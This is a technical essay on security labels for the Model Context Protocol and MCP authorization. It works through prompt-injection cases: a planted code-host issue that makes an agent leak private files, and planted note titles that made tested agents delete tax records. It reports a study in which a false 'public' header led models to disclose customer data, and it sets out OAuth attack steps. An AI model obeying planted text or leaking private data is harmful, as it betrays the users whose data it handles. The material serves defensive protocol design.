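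A yes-or-no `privateHint` also doesn't record who may read the data. Suppose Alice wants to copy a paragraph from one private repository into another that she shares with Bob. The hint indicates that the paragraph is private, but the host can't use it to check whether Bob may read it. In *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling information flow in agents, a label contains the permitted readers and a level of trust, so the host could check whether Bob is a permitted reader. That works well inside one company with one staff directory. Between companies, the code-hosting service may identify Bob by a username and the document service by an email address, and the host has to establish that both belong to the same person. SEP-1913's hint avoids that problem because it doesn't identify any readers.

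Some results need more than one label. If Alice searches all her repositories for a phrase, the result may mix public and private files. With a single label, the whole result is private. With SEP-1913's labels for single items, the server can mark each file separately:

```json
"content": [
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "public-repo/README: ...",
    "_meta": { "com.example/trust": { "privateHint": false } }
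  },
  {
    "type": "text",
    "text": "private-repo/README: ...",
    "_meta": { "com.example/trust": { "privateHint": true } }
  }
]
```

The host can then show the model the public file and keep the private one behind a placeholder, as Microsoft's FIDES does. This doesn't help if the host puts both files into the model's context. Item labels are also coarser than the field labels that FIDES accepts. To let a host hide an issue's text but show its number, a server would have to return the two as separate items, and few programmers will do that.

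### Asking about a particular call

A hint in a tool definition has to cover the worst the tool can do. Morrow's example in SEP-1862 is a `manage_files` tool that can read or delete files. It has to be marked as destructive, so the user gets a warning even when the call would only read a file. SEP-1862 would add a `tools/resolve` request, in which the client sends the tool's name and the arguments for a planned call. The server returns the tool's definition with hints for that call.

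For the code host, this would remove another needless block. A pull request to a private repository stays among the people with access to it, but the pull-request tool's general hint has to cover public repositories too. The client could ask first:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/resolve",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": { "owner": "alice", "repo": "private-repo" }
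  }
}
```

The code host could reply with a narrower hint:

```json
{
  "tool": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "openWorldHint": false }
  }
}
```

For the public repository, the reply would have `openWorldHint` set to true, and the client would stop the leak as before.

The proposal first covered only annotations. A reviewer warned that MCP might end up with a separate preliminary request for every kind of information, so Morrow changed the reply to a complete tool definition, which could later include costs or required permissions. Connor Peet of Microsoft then asked what a client should do if the returned definition has a different argument schema, since the arguments the model has just written might no longer be valid. SEP-1862 became a draft in February 2026, when it gained a sponsor.

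The preliminary request can itself leak data. A client asking about publishing a page might send the document service the page's full text, which would give the other company the text before the client gets an answer. A host would have to check its labels before `tools/resolve`, as it does before `tools/call`, or omit the private arguments from the request, as in the example above.

The two proposals apply at different times. A label on a result arrives after the agent has read the data, which is too late for a policy that forbids reading private data in an untrusted context. `tools/resolve` could warn the client in advance that a repository is private. But a server often can't predict what a search will find, so the result still needs its own label. Morrow plans to use both, and the tool descriptions in APPA also include the label expected on a result.

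### Labels that stay with the tool

Most of the other drafts add hints to the tool definition. SEP-1560 proposes a `secretHint`, SEP-1561 an `unsafeOutputHint` and SEP-1487 the `trustedHint` mentioned earlier. All three still needed a sponsor in March 2026. SEP-1984, a larger set of annotations for company governance and user interfaces, had reached draft status. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, objected to an early version because he couldn't see how the annotations would change a client's behavior. Whether a client would act differently is a good test for any label, and "private" passes because a client can refuse to send private data to an outside tool.

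It is unclear where another proposed set of labels came from. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, SEP-1075 contains the fields `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`, one for each part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The Model Context Protocol project credits those names to a commenter on Willison's newsletter, and its March list of open proposals doesn't include SEP-1075. The three fields still illustrate how much a label on a tool can express.

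A host could check them before any tool runs and warn the user that the connected tools make a leak possible. But the code host's server alone has tools of all three kinds, so everyone who connects it would get the warning, and most would learn to ignore it. The host could do better by waiting until the agent calls a tool that reads untrusted content, and treating the session as tainted from then on. This would stop the attack through the planted issue, but it would also stop an agent that had read a public issue and then a public file from opening a harmless pull request, because the file-reading tool is marked as reading private data whichever file it opens. To avoid that mistake, the host would need a label on the result of each call.

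One practical advantage of labeling tools is that the server doesn't have to supply the labels. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method in which a language model reads each tool's description and writes its labels. The model's instructions include a sample answer for a tool that reads a note. The answer marks the note's content as unfiltered, because no trusted party has reviewed it for malicious text, and its sensitivity as low. The unfiltered label is sensible for any note, but the low-sensitivity label is wrong for a note that contains a bank password, and no tool description would reveal that a note contains one.

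### Making labels compulsory

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that clients can't enforce rules based on optional hints, because servers may not provide them. It proposes requiring servers to supply key-value tags covering at least what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. A host could then block data tagged `{'confidentiality': 'private'}` from entering a tool tagged `{'capabilities': 'external_write'}`.

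In their example, private information leaks without an attacker. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease to a calendar, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, then emails the colleagues and mentions the appointment. If the calendar server had tagged the event as private, the host could have blocked the email or asked the user first.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with a formal model in Alloy, a language for describing systems. Alloy's analyzer searches for sequences of steps that break a rule. Without policies, it soon found sequences in which private data reached an external email. With policies and user confirmation, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The search covered only sequences of limited length, and the model assumed that the labels were there. The results show that the rules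 are consistent and useful if servers provide correct labels, but a formal model cannot show whether servers would provide them.

The proposal also doesn't fully fit its calendar example. Doshi and colleagues want to put the tags in the tool's declaration, which the server's author writes once, but some calendar events are private and others aren't. They acknowledge that such labels have to be assigned at run time. A requirement that covered only declarations would give every event the same tag, whether it was a team lunch or a clinic appointment.

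Any optional system needs a rule for missing labels. If a host treats unlabeled data as private and untrusted, as with the existing hints, one old server without labels makes the whole conversation private and untrusted. If it treats that data as public and trusted, an attacker only needs to find a server without labels. *APPA* records a missing label as "Unknown", a separate value that doesn't rank anywhere between trusted and suspicious. A host can then respond to it differently, for example by asking the user. Doshi and colleagues allow a server to answer "unsure", which could trigger the same question. That option is useful even if labels are compulsory, because a tool author who doesn't know the answer may otherwise pick whichever value makes the tool work.

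| Proposal | What has the label | When the server sets it | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hints | Tool | Once | In MCP since March 2025 |
| SEP-1487, 1560, 1561 | Tool | Once | No sponsor |
| SEP-1984 | Tool | Once | Draft |
| SEP-1075, as described above | Tool | Once | Not on the project's March list |
| SEP-1862 | One intended call | Before the call | Draft |
| SEP-1913 | Results, single items and requests | With each result; the client labels requests | Draft |
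| Doshi and colleagues | Tool and its data | In the declaration, with some labels at run time | Research proposal |

### A few levels or any number of tags

SEP-1913 has a short, fixed list of fields, so a host's developers can write rules for all of them. However, such a short list gives very different kinds of data the same value. A salary and a medical diagnosis might both be "high", though a payroll service should receive only the salary. *SMCP* (2026), a proposed secure version of MCP, similarly reserves one `dataSensitivity` field in the security information that accompanies every message.

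With open tags, a server could mark the salary as `payroll` and the diagnosis as `health`. The difficulty is that different companies will choose different words. If a code host tags a file `restricted` and the host's rule looks for `private`, the rule doesn't match. What happens next depends on how the host uses the tags. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) gives every item a set of tags and every destination a clearance, which is the set of tags it may receive:

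```
an item may go to a destination only if
every tag on the item is in the destination's clearance
```

When items are combined, the result has all their tags. An unfamiliar tag is in nobody's clearance, so data carrying it stays where it is. A list of forbidden combinations, like the blocking rule in Doshi and colleagues' example, lets data with unfamiliar tags through unless another rule catches it. Companies that want open tags would do better with clearances, even though someone has to clear each new tag by hand before data carrying it can move.

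A protocol could also combine the two approaches, with a small set of fields that every client understands and room for private tags. The `_meta` field in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can already hold private tags. The MCP project's interest group lists the choice between a few well-defined hints and a richer vocabulary as an open question.

### Who holds the running label?

Some component has to store the combined label between calls. MCP's July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, so SEP-1913's rule that sensitivity never falls within a session makes sense only if "session" means the agent's whole conversation. A server receives only the calls that the agent makes to it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a gateway that handled a whole session could previously see the complete interaction, but now each request may reach a different copy of the server.

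The host is the natural place to keep the label, since it handles everything the model reads. It also has to copy the label whenever the data moves, such as when it summarizes a long conversation, hands part of the task to a second agent or saves a note for later. Otherwise, the tainted data will appear untainted.

A gateway can also keep a running label if every call passes through it and it can identify which calls belong to the same conversation. But it will miss any private document the user pastes into the chat and anything the agent reads with the host's built-in tools. The Model Context Protocol project's security group regards interceptors, which inspect messages in transit, as the main place to enforce security decisions at run time. An interceptor that sees only part of the conversation needs the host to send the label with the request, which SEP-1913's request fields would allow.

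The client should add the label itself, in a part of the message that the model doesn't write. A server could instead file the label under a basket number or one of the similar identifiers that replaced sessions, but the model writes that identifier as an argument, and planted text might cause it to use a different one.

Data that the agent stores with a server needs a label that outlasts the conversation. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a broker between the agent and its tools saves a label with every stored entry, and the label includes the tags of everything the writer could see. Under SEP-1913, a document service could similarly keep the label it received with a draft page and return it whenever an agent opens the page. If the service discards the label, an agent that opens the page in a new conversation will have no record that the text came from Alice's private repository.

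## Why should a client believe a label, and does it help?

A client usually can't check a label against the data, so it has to decide whether to trust whoever wrote the label. This is less of a problem in attacks like the planted issue, where the server is honest and only the text it passes on is hostile. An honest label then helps only if the client acts on it, and few clients act even on the simple hints that MCP has now.

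### The objection from lying servers

The argument against labels written by servers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The server that returns the data also writes the label.
2. A hostile server can write any label it likes, such as "trusted" on a page full of planted instructions.
3. The client receives only the data and the label, and can't tell from these who was able to write the data or who may read it.
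4. So a client can rely on a label only if it already trusts the server, and labels protect users only from servers that weren't going to harm them.

Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, raised this problem when he reviewed the original proposal for annotations. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable" (quoted in Model Context Protocol's review of the subject). Basil Hosmer went further and wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including a tool's display title.

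As a compromise, the project calls every annotation a hint and requires clients to distrust hints by default, but allows a client to rely on hints from a server it has reason to trust. In practice, most clients have no information about a server except that the user installed it, and they treat that as reason enough. They therefore give a company's internal server the same trust as one downloaded from a stranger.

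The Model Context Protocol project also distinguishes hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which software enforces. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, the project wants the property enforced in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead. Suppose a server's author declares that a tool never uses the network. A client might take this as a hint and skip a warning. If the operator runs the server in a container without network access, the declaration becomes a contract, and the tool merely breaks if the declaration is false.

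A container can't turn a taint label into a contract, because it can't detect whether a stranger wrote an issue. The host can strictly enforce a rule against sending private data to outsiders, but the rule still depends on the label, which is only a hint.

### An honest server with hostile content

The conclusion in step 4 assumes that trusting a server means trusting everything it returns. In the code-hosting attack, the server was genuine, and the attacker was a stranger who had filed an issue. The code host knows that anyone can file issues and has no reason to hide it. Without a label, a client that trusts the code host must either trust the planted issue or distrust the owner's files. A label lets the client treat the issue and the files differently.

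WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser, already has a hint for this case. *WebMCPAnnotation interface*, in the documentation for the browser-automation library Puppeteer, describes `untrustedContent`, which marks tools whose output may contain text from users or third parties. A shop could set it on the tool that returns customer reviews without suggesting that the shop itself is dishonest.

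The damage a false label can do also depends on what the label describes. A hostile code host would gain little by labeling Alice's private repository public, since it already has the files and could publish them itself. A hostile weather service could do more damage by labeling planted text as trusted, because the agent might then follow instructions in the text, fetch Alice's files from the code host and send them to the weather service. A client therefore has more reason to believe a server's labels about the confidentiality of its own data than its labels about that data's trustworthiness.

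Honest servers make mistakes too, and the cost depends on the direction of the mistake.

| Wrong label | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "Untrusted" on the owner's own text | The host blocks harmless actions or asks about them | Usefulness |
| "Private" on public data | The host refuses to share it | Usefulness |
| "Trusted" on a stranger's text | Planted instructions can trigger sensitive tools | Safety |
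| "Public" on private data | The data can leave | Safety |

A client can use this asymmetry by choosing its own default label for each server and letting the server only tighten it:

```
confidentiality = max(client's default, server's label)
integrity       = min(client's default, server's label)
```

A lying server can then make itself less useful, but it can't gain trust. The rule makes labels pointless under the most cautious default, however, because a server already treated as private and untrusted has nothing left to tighten. To benefit from labels, whoever deploys the agent has to vet some servers and either give them a milder default or let their labels relax the cautious one. The objection is right that this takes prior trust. But labels can show a client which of a code host's thousands of files and issues a stranger wrote, information that vetting the host once can't provide.

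False "untrusted" labels may eventually cost safety as well, because users who keep getting asked about harmless steps stop checking.

### How many servers set hints, and who reads them?

MCP has no taint labels, but its four existing hints show how often optional labels are filled in. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried all 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. About half returned tools, 98,291 in total, and 74.0% of the tools had at least one hint. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools, with all four hints filled in, mostly from one template. Without that publisher, the share with at least one hint falls to 52.8%.

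Coverage is lower among servers that run on the user's own machine. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 of them at random and started 195, of which 194 offered tools. Of those 194, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, leaving 58.8% of the tools without a hint. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked one, so a survey of well-known servers overstates coverage.

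Neither survey checked whether the hints were correct. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) partly address this question in *When Neither Side Confirms*, which examines the source code of servers from 1,000 repositories. Two language models judged which tools could do lasting harm, such as deleting files or sending money, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then paired these destructive tools with 41 open-source hosts and kits for building agents. In 74.9% of the pairs, the tool would run without enforced human approval.

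They also calculated that the unapproved share would drop to 5.4% if every host asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. The remaining tools are destructive, but their developers marked them as safe and the tools don't ask for confirmation themselves. Including destructive tools that the team's automatic search had missed raises the share to at least 10.6%. Some of those hints may be correct, because the models classified a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

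Missing hints, by contrast, mostly reduce usefulness. Under the same cautious rule, hosts would ask about 82.4% of the harmless tools that the search program had flagged as destructive, up from 19.9% now.

Few hosts follow any such rule. Of the 41 that Yao and colleagues examined, 32 have no approval step by default. Seven ask for approval before ordinary calls, though one of these, VS Code, does not ask for tools marked read-only. Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. Only OpenAI's Codex CLI bases the decision on the annotations. Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts.

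Even clients that use hints may interpret them differently. A reviewer on GitHub, s-zanella, advised developers to always set `openWorldHint` explicitly because some clients treat a missing value differently from `true`, although the two are equivalent under the specification. As of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in its approval prompts. The closest feature in production was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of users had turned on.

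Yao and colleagues also tested what can happen when agents ignore a correct hint. They built an honest server with a tool for deleting notes, marked the tool as destructive, and planted an instruction among the note titles telling the model to delete some tax records. They then connected the server to agents built with four common kits and powered by five low-cost models. The models tried to delete the tax records 180 times and succeeded every time. None of the agents had code that acted on the hint.

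### Who else could write the label?

The organization that deploys the agent could label the tools itself. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, presents SAMOS, a gateway that enforces such labels. Each tool has two labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low confidentiality. The tool's developer can supply the labels, and the organization's administrator can add or change them. Every session starts at low confidentiality unless the user chooses otherwise, and the gateway updates the session's level after each call.

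Ntousakis works through the attack on the code host. The agent lists the public issues, which leaves the session at the low level. The planted issue then makes the agent try to open a private repository, and the gateway blocks the read. Ntousakis states in the thesis that SAMOS stops the attack and preserves the original functionality, but reports no rates for completed tasks or blocked attacks, so the evidence is this one case.

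SAMOS blocks the attack at the private read, one step earlier than a plain confidentiality rule, which would block it at the public pull request. SAMOS has no integrity label, so in effect it treats all public data as untrusted. This catches the planted issue, but as described, SAMOS would also stop an agent that had read only Alice's own public README from opening one of her private files.

SAMOS also depends partly on the server, because no single label fits a file-reading tool that opens both public and private files. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could return each file's confidentiality with its result, but the client would then be relying on a label written by the server again. The developer could instead split the tool into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. An administrator can label those two correctly, but the server still has to refuse when an agent requests a private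 file through the public tool. The thesis assumes that tools behave correctly.

The design's optional annotations offer a stronger defense against servers that supply false labels. These annotations list the network addresses, files and programs a tool needs. Ntousakis proposes turning them into container settings, so that a server can't reach anything it didn't declare. This would make the annotations enforceable, but only for servers that the organization runs itself.

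A certifier could check labels on behalf of many clients. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) suggests that the platforms that publish servers could require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, especially for high-impact tools. A reviewer could also check that a code host's server copies each repository's visibility setting into the label. But the operator of a remote server can change the code after the review. A signature on the tool's definition doesn't solve this, because a tool can keep the same signed description while the code behind it changes, as Acharya and Gupta point out in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026).

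The client could also ignore the servers' labels and assign its own. In MCPShield, a design that Acharya and Gupta have not implemented, the client labels data by the group of servers it came from and sends it only to servers cleared for that label. A server therefore can't mislabel its data. But everything from the code host gets the same label, including the stranger's issue and the private files. The pull request goes back to the same code host, so it passes the clearance check and the private files still leak. The check would, however, stop the agent from publishing the private text through a document service with a lower clearance.

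Only the server has information about who can write to a particular issue list, so no other source of labels can replace it. It would probably work best for the deploying organization to choose which servers to trust, for those servers to label each result, and for the client to apply a cautious default to results from all other servers.

### Two precedents

Computer scientists have worked on labels between parties that don't trust each other since the 1990s. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov gave every part of a label an owner. In their example, a customer gives financial data to a tax preparer's program, which also uses the preparer's confidential database. The finished tax form carries both parties' restrictions:

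```
{ customer: customer;  preparer: preparer }
```

Each entry names an owner and the readers that owner allows. A reader needs permission from every owner, so at first nobody may read the form. The preparer then removes its own restriction, which leaves `{ customer: customer }`, so the customer can read the result. The preparer can't remove the customer's restriction, so it can't pass the customer's data to anyone else.

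This requires a computer that both parties trust to enforce the label. DStar, which Nickolai Zeldovich, Silas Boyd-Wickizer and David Mazières presented in 2008, extends the idea to networks in which no machine has everyone's trust. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles its labeled traffic. Whoever creates a category of secret data signs statements naming the exporters that may handle it, and an exporter sends the data only to others with that permission. An attacker who takes over one machine can leak only the data whose owners trusted that machine. Each category's name includes a public key, so two companies can't confuse their categories by choosing the same word.

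This suggests that a label in a tool protocol should record whose restriction it is, which SEP-1913's yes-or-no `privateHint` doesn't do. Suppose an agent combines Alice's notes with a payroll record, and the result is marked private. If Alice then agrees to publish her notes, the host can't tell from the hint that the payroll company's restriction still applies. Labels that name their owners would solve this, but companies would need a common way to identify owners. DStar also relies on an operating system that tracks labels inside each machine, and few MCP servers are likely to run on one.

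The other precedent, CALIPSO, is much simpler. Published by the IETF as RFC 5570 in 2009, it puts a sensitivity label on each IPv6 packet, with a level, a set of compartments and a number for the scheme that defines them. The specification restricts CALIPSO to multi-level secure networks that are "both trusted and trustworthy", such as those that handle classified data. One reason is that, under the option's code, a router that doesn't recognize the option skips it and processes the packet as usual, so the label protects nothing there.

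MCP clients likewise ignore metadata they don't recognize. CALIPSO suggests that a plain label without owners or proof is good enough inside one company that controls the host, the gateway and the servers, but can't be relied on between unrelated companies. CALIPSO's scheme number would still be worth copying, because a client could use it to avoid assuming that one company's "medium" means the same as another's.

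### A test of labels between MCP and A2A

Ordinary code checks the labels described so far, but a label can also be text that the model reads. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested what models do with such a label when they pass data from an MCP tool to another agent over A2A.

In each trial, the test program fetched a fictional customer record through a local MCP server and showed it to a model. The model then chose either to send a message to a remote A2A agent or to stop. Its standing instructions forbade sending confidential, internal or sensitive content unless the user or the task explicitly authorized it. The record began with a "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY" header, a "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE" header, or no header. The rest was the same in all three versions and included a name, an email address, a phone number,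 an account number, an internal note and a credential.

Mahapatra used ten records, covering areas such as healthcare billing and payroll, and ran each version four times with each of four models, for 480 trials in total. A trial counted as a disclosure if the message contained at least one of the six values word for word. The table shows disclosures out of 40 trials.

| Model | "Confidential" header | No header | "Public" header |
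|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 37 |

The test can't show whether the confidential header protects anything, because the models disclosed almost nothing even without a header. The public header had a clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5, which disclosed more with it than without it for all ten records. Luna disclosed more for seven records and Sol for four.

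The header seems to have affected whether Claude sent a message and whether Luna included the values in its messages. Claude rarely sent a message unless the record was marked public, and every message it sent contained at least one of the values. Luna sent a message in at least 90% of trials whatever the header was, but included values only when the record was marked public.

Sharing a record marked public is reasonable if the mark is correct. But the models were cautious with the same values when there was no header, so the result also indicates what a false "public" label could do. Anyone who can edit a document can add that label at the top. Most disclosures were names and account numbers, and the credential itself appeared only once, in a message from Sol.

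An earlier experiment by Mahapatra used the same four models but had no version without a header. It found gaps in the same direction for Claude, Sol and Luna, and Terra again disclosed nothing. The experiment also tested a false claim of authority, in which the remote agent replied that someone had already approved an action and told the model to carry it out. No model requested the action in any of 319 trials, with or without the false claim, so the test doesn't show whether such claims work. But Claude stopped in only 25% of trials with the false claim, compared with 95% without it, and often ran a harmless diagnostic check instead.

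The study is small and covers one arrangement. It simulated everything except the models, used one set of standing instructions, and ran both companies' models at low reasoning effort. Repeated trials with the same record aren't independent, so Mahapatra reports no significance tests. A paraphrased secret would have counted as no disclosure. The study also didn't compare the A2A agent with any other kind of destination, so the results can't show that crossing between protocols made any difference.

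### When the next protocol has no field for the label

The models almost never included the header when they sent the data. For every model and version of the record, it appeared in at most one message in 40. When Claude sent a customer's details to the remote agent, nothing marked whether that agent could pass them on.

A machine-readable label could disappear just as easily. A2A messages have a general metadata field but no standard taint label, so a host that receives a labeled result over MCP and passes it on over A2A has to choose what to do with the label:

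- It can drop the label. The receiving agent then applies its own default, and if that is "public", Alice's private plans may leave through that agent's tools.
- It can write the label into the message as text. The receiving model may respect it, but Mahapatra's results suggest that this varies from model to model.
- It can put the label in the metadata field under a private key, which helps only if the receiving host recognizes the key and enforces the label.
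- It can treat the other agent as a sink, check the label before sending, and send only what any outsider may read.

Only the last option protects the data without the receiver's cooperation, so it is the safest default. It also rules out some useful work, such as having another company's agent translate a private report. If Alice approves that transfer, the host still needs to label the translation when it comes back. The translation should be at least as private as the report, since it repeats the same content. Unless Alice also vouches for the translator, the host should mark the translation untrusted, even if she wrote the whole report herself.

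## How does a tool server know who is calling?

A remote MCP server identifies its caller by an access token, which the client sends with every request. The client gets the token through OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. Normally, the token shows which user authorized which application. It doesn't identify the model, the conversation or the text that led to the call.

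The client requests data from the MCP server, which controls access to it. A third program, the authorization server, logs the user in, prompts them to approve the client's access and issues the token. It may belong to the company that runs the MCP server or to a different one, such as the provider of an employer's single sign-on.

### From a refused call to an accepted one

Suppose Alice adds her code host's server, at the invented address `https://mcp.codehost.example`, to a chat application. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence below, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) describes most of the attacks the sequence is meant to stop.

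1. The client calls the server without a token, and the server refuses. The refusal contains the address of a metadata document and should also name the scopes (permissions) that the call needs.

   ```http
   HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
   WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
     resource_metadata="https://mcp.codehost.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
     scope="issues:read"
   ```

This keeps out strangers who have only the server's address. The refusal lists the required scopes, so the client can ask Alice for only those, and anyone who later steals the token gets less access.

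2. The client fetches the metadata document, whose format comes from RFC 9728, and finds the authorization server's address in it.

   ```json
   {
     "resource": "https://mcp.codehost.example",
     "authorization_servers": ["https://login.codehost.example"],
     "scopes_supported": ["issues:read"]
   }
   ```

The client may send this MCP server only tokens from that authorization server, so a hostile MCP server can't collect the tokens for Alice's other accounts. The client also reads the authorization server's own metadata, records its exact identifier (the issuer), and stops if the metadata doesn't list support for PKCE, which step 4 requires.

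3. The client identifies itself with a web address, such as `https://chat.example/client.json`. The application's developer publishes a Client ID Metadata Document there, with the application's name and the return addresses to which the authorization server may send the user's browser after approval. The authorization server fetches the document and rejects any return address that isn't in it. This stops an attacker from borrowing the chat application's identity and having Alice's approval delivered to the attacker's website.

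4. The client creates a random secret, called the verifier, and opens Alice's browser at the authorization server with a hash of it.

   ```
   challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
   ```

Alice logs in and approves, and her browser brings a one-time code back to the client. The client has to present the verifier to exchange the code for a token. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it, because they can't work out the verifier from the hash. This method is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE).

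5. In both the approval request and the token request, the client names the MCP server it wants the token for. It uses the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707, and the authorization server records the address as the token's audience. Suppose Alice's employer uses one authorization server for the code host and for a badly secured weather server. A thief who breaks into the weather server may find Alice's token there, but the code host will reject it because it has the wrong audience.

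6. The client repeats its call with the token in a header.

   ```http
   POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
   Host: mcp.codehost.example
   Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
   ```

The server checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and issued for this server. It returns 401 if any check fails, and 403 if the token lacks a scope the call needs.

Anyone who holds such a token can use it until it expires, so authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens. Step 5 also depends on the authorization server, which may issue a token with no audience to check if it ignores the `resource` parameter. The client has to send that parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it.

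Step 2 creates a risk because the client fetches addresses supplied by a server it doesn't yet trust. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a hostile server that supplies `http://169.254.169.254/`, where cloud machines can fetch their own credentials. A client running on such a machine might request the page and leak its contents in an error message. Clients can prevent this by refusing to fetch private network addresses.

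The server also has to use the token to protect anything it stores between calls. For example, an attacker could guess the ID number of Alice's shopping basket and send it to the shop's server as an argument. The Model Context Protocol project recommends storing the basket under both its number and Alice's user ID, taken from her verified token, and refusing anyone else who sends that number.

### How the flow took shape

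MCP did not require authentication for remote servers when it launched in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect local tools. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth with PKCE and recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself with an authorization server. The June 2025 revision added the metadata document, the `resource` parameter and the requirement to check a token's audience. In November 2025, Client ID Metadata Documents became the recommended way for a client to identify itself, and Dynamic Client Registration became optional. The July 2026 revision made several corrections to the OAuth flow. Servers from every stage are still running, and many predate one or more of these protections.

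### The July 2026 corrections

The most important correction is a check against mix-up attacks. A chat application may use dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them. Suppose Alice connects the application to a hostile MCP server. The application sends her browser to the attacker's authorization server, which redirects it to the code host's real login page. Alice approves, and the code host's authorization server returns a code. The application treats the code as coming from the attacker's authorization server and sends it there to be redeemed. The attacker can then use it to get a token for Alice's repositories.

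PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the client sends the verifier to the attacker along with the code. The `resource` parameter doesn't help either, because the attacker's authorization server receives the request and can change it before passing it on.

RFC 9207 solves the problem with a field called `iss`. The authorization server puts its own identifier in this field when it returns the code, and the client compares it, character by character, with the issuer it recorded in step 2. If they differ, the client must discard the code. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say this takes little effort and defends against an attack that is more common when one client deals with many servers.

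The revision makes the client's side of this check mandatory but only recommends that authorization servers send `iss`. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), written for the Agentic AI Foundation, is therefore only partly right that the revision turned the lessons of earlier failures into "non-negotiable requirements". If a server omits `iss` and its metadata doesn't state that it will be included, the client proceeds without the check, and the attack still works. The Model Context Protocol project expects to make the field compulsory in a future revision.

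Another correction limits the reuse of stored credentials. A client may keep the ID and password it got when it registered with an authorization server. If the MCP server's metadata then points to a different authorization server, the client must register with the new server instead of sending it the old credentials. Otherwise, an attacker who changed the metadata could collect the client's credentials.

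The July revision also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration in favor of metadata documents. With dynamic registration, a client sends its name and return addresses to the authorization server and gets an ID back. If registration is open, an attacker can register under a well-known application's name with their own return address. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) keeps dynamic registration for authorization servers that don't support the documents, and the project's deprecation policy guarantees at least twelve months before its removal. A client and server that already have a relationship can still agree on an ID in advance, and the client should use that ID if it has one.

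Metadata documents tie a client's identity to a web domain, so an attacker can't publish one at `chat.example` without controlling that site. But the attacker can publish a document on another domain and put the chat application's name in it. Alice can notice the deception only if the approval page shows the domain and she reads it.

Desktop applications are harder to protect because they usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address on the user's machine. A malicious program on that machine can present the real application's metadata document and wait for the code at a `localhost` address. The approval page will then show the real application's name and domain, so the Model Context Protocol project recommends an extra warning for clients whose only return address is local.

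### Confused deputies and forwarded tokens

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An MCP server can become one if it stands in front of another company's service. Suppose a company runs an MCP server for a calendar service. The calendar service gives this server one fixed client ID, whatever application is connecting through it. Alice approves the server once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again. The attack then proceeds as follows:

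1. The attacker registers a client at the MCP server with `https://attacker.example` as its return address, and sends Alice a link that starts a login for it.
2. Alice clicks the link. The calendar service recognizes the fixed client ID and the cookie, so it skips its approval page.
3. The calendar service returns its code to the MCP server, which issues a code of its own and sends it to `attacker.example`.
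4. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and uses the MCP server to read Alice's calendar.

To prevent the attack, the MCP server must show its own approval page for each new client before it contacts the calendar service. The page has to name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the return address. Alice would then see `attacker.example` before anything reached her calendar account. PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started the login and so has the verifier. Metadata documents wouldn't be enough either, since the attacker can publish one instead of registering.

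MCP also bans token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Suppose a reporting server summarizes activity on the code host. Its developer could save work by having the server accept clients' code-host tokens and forward them. But then anyone with a stolen code-host token could use the reporting server to fetch Alice's data. The code host's logs might also show Alice's chat application as the caller instead of the reporting server, which would make any investigation harder.

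The reporting server should instead accept only tokens issued for itself and get a separate token from the code host. Of 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, 81 logged in to another service on the user's behalf. With separate tokens, the code host has to trust the reporting server to use Alice's permission only for what she asked, a problem that grows when several agents pass work along a chain.

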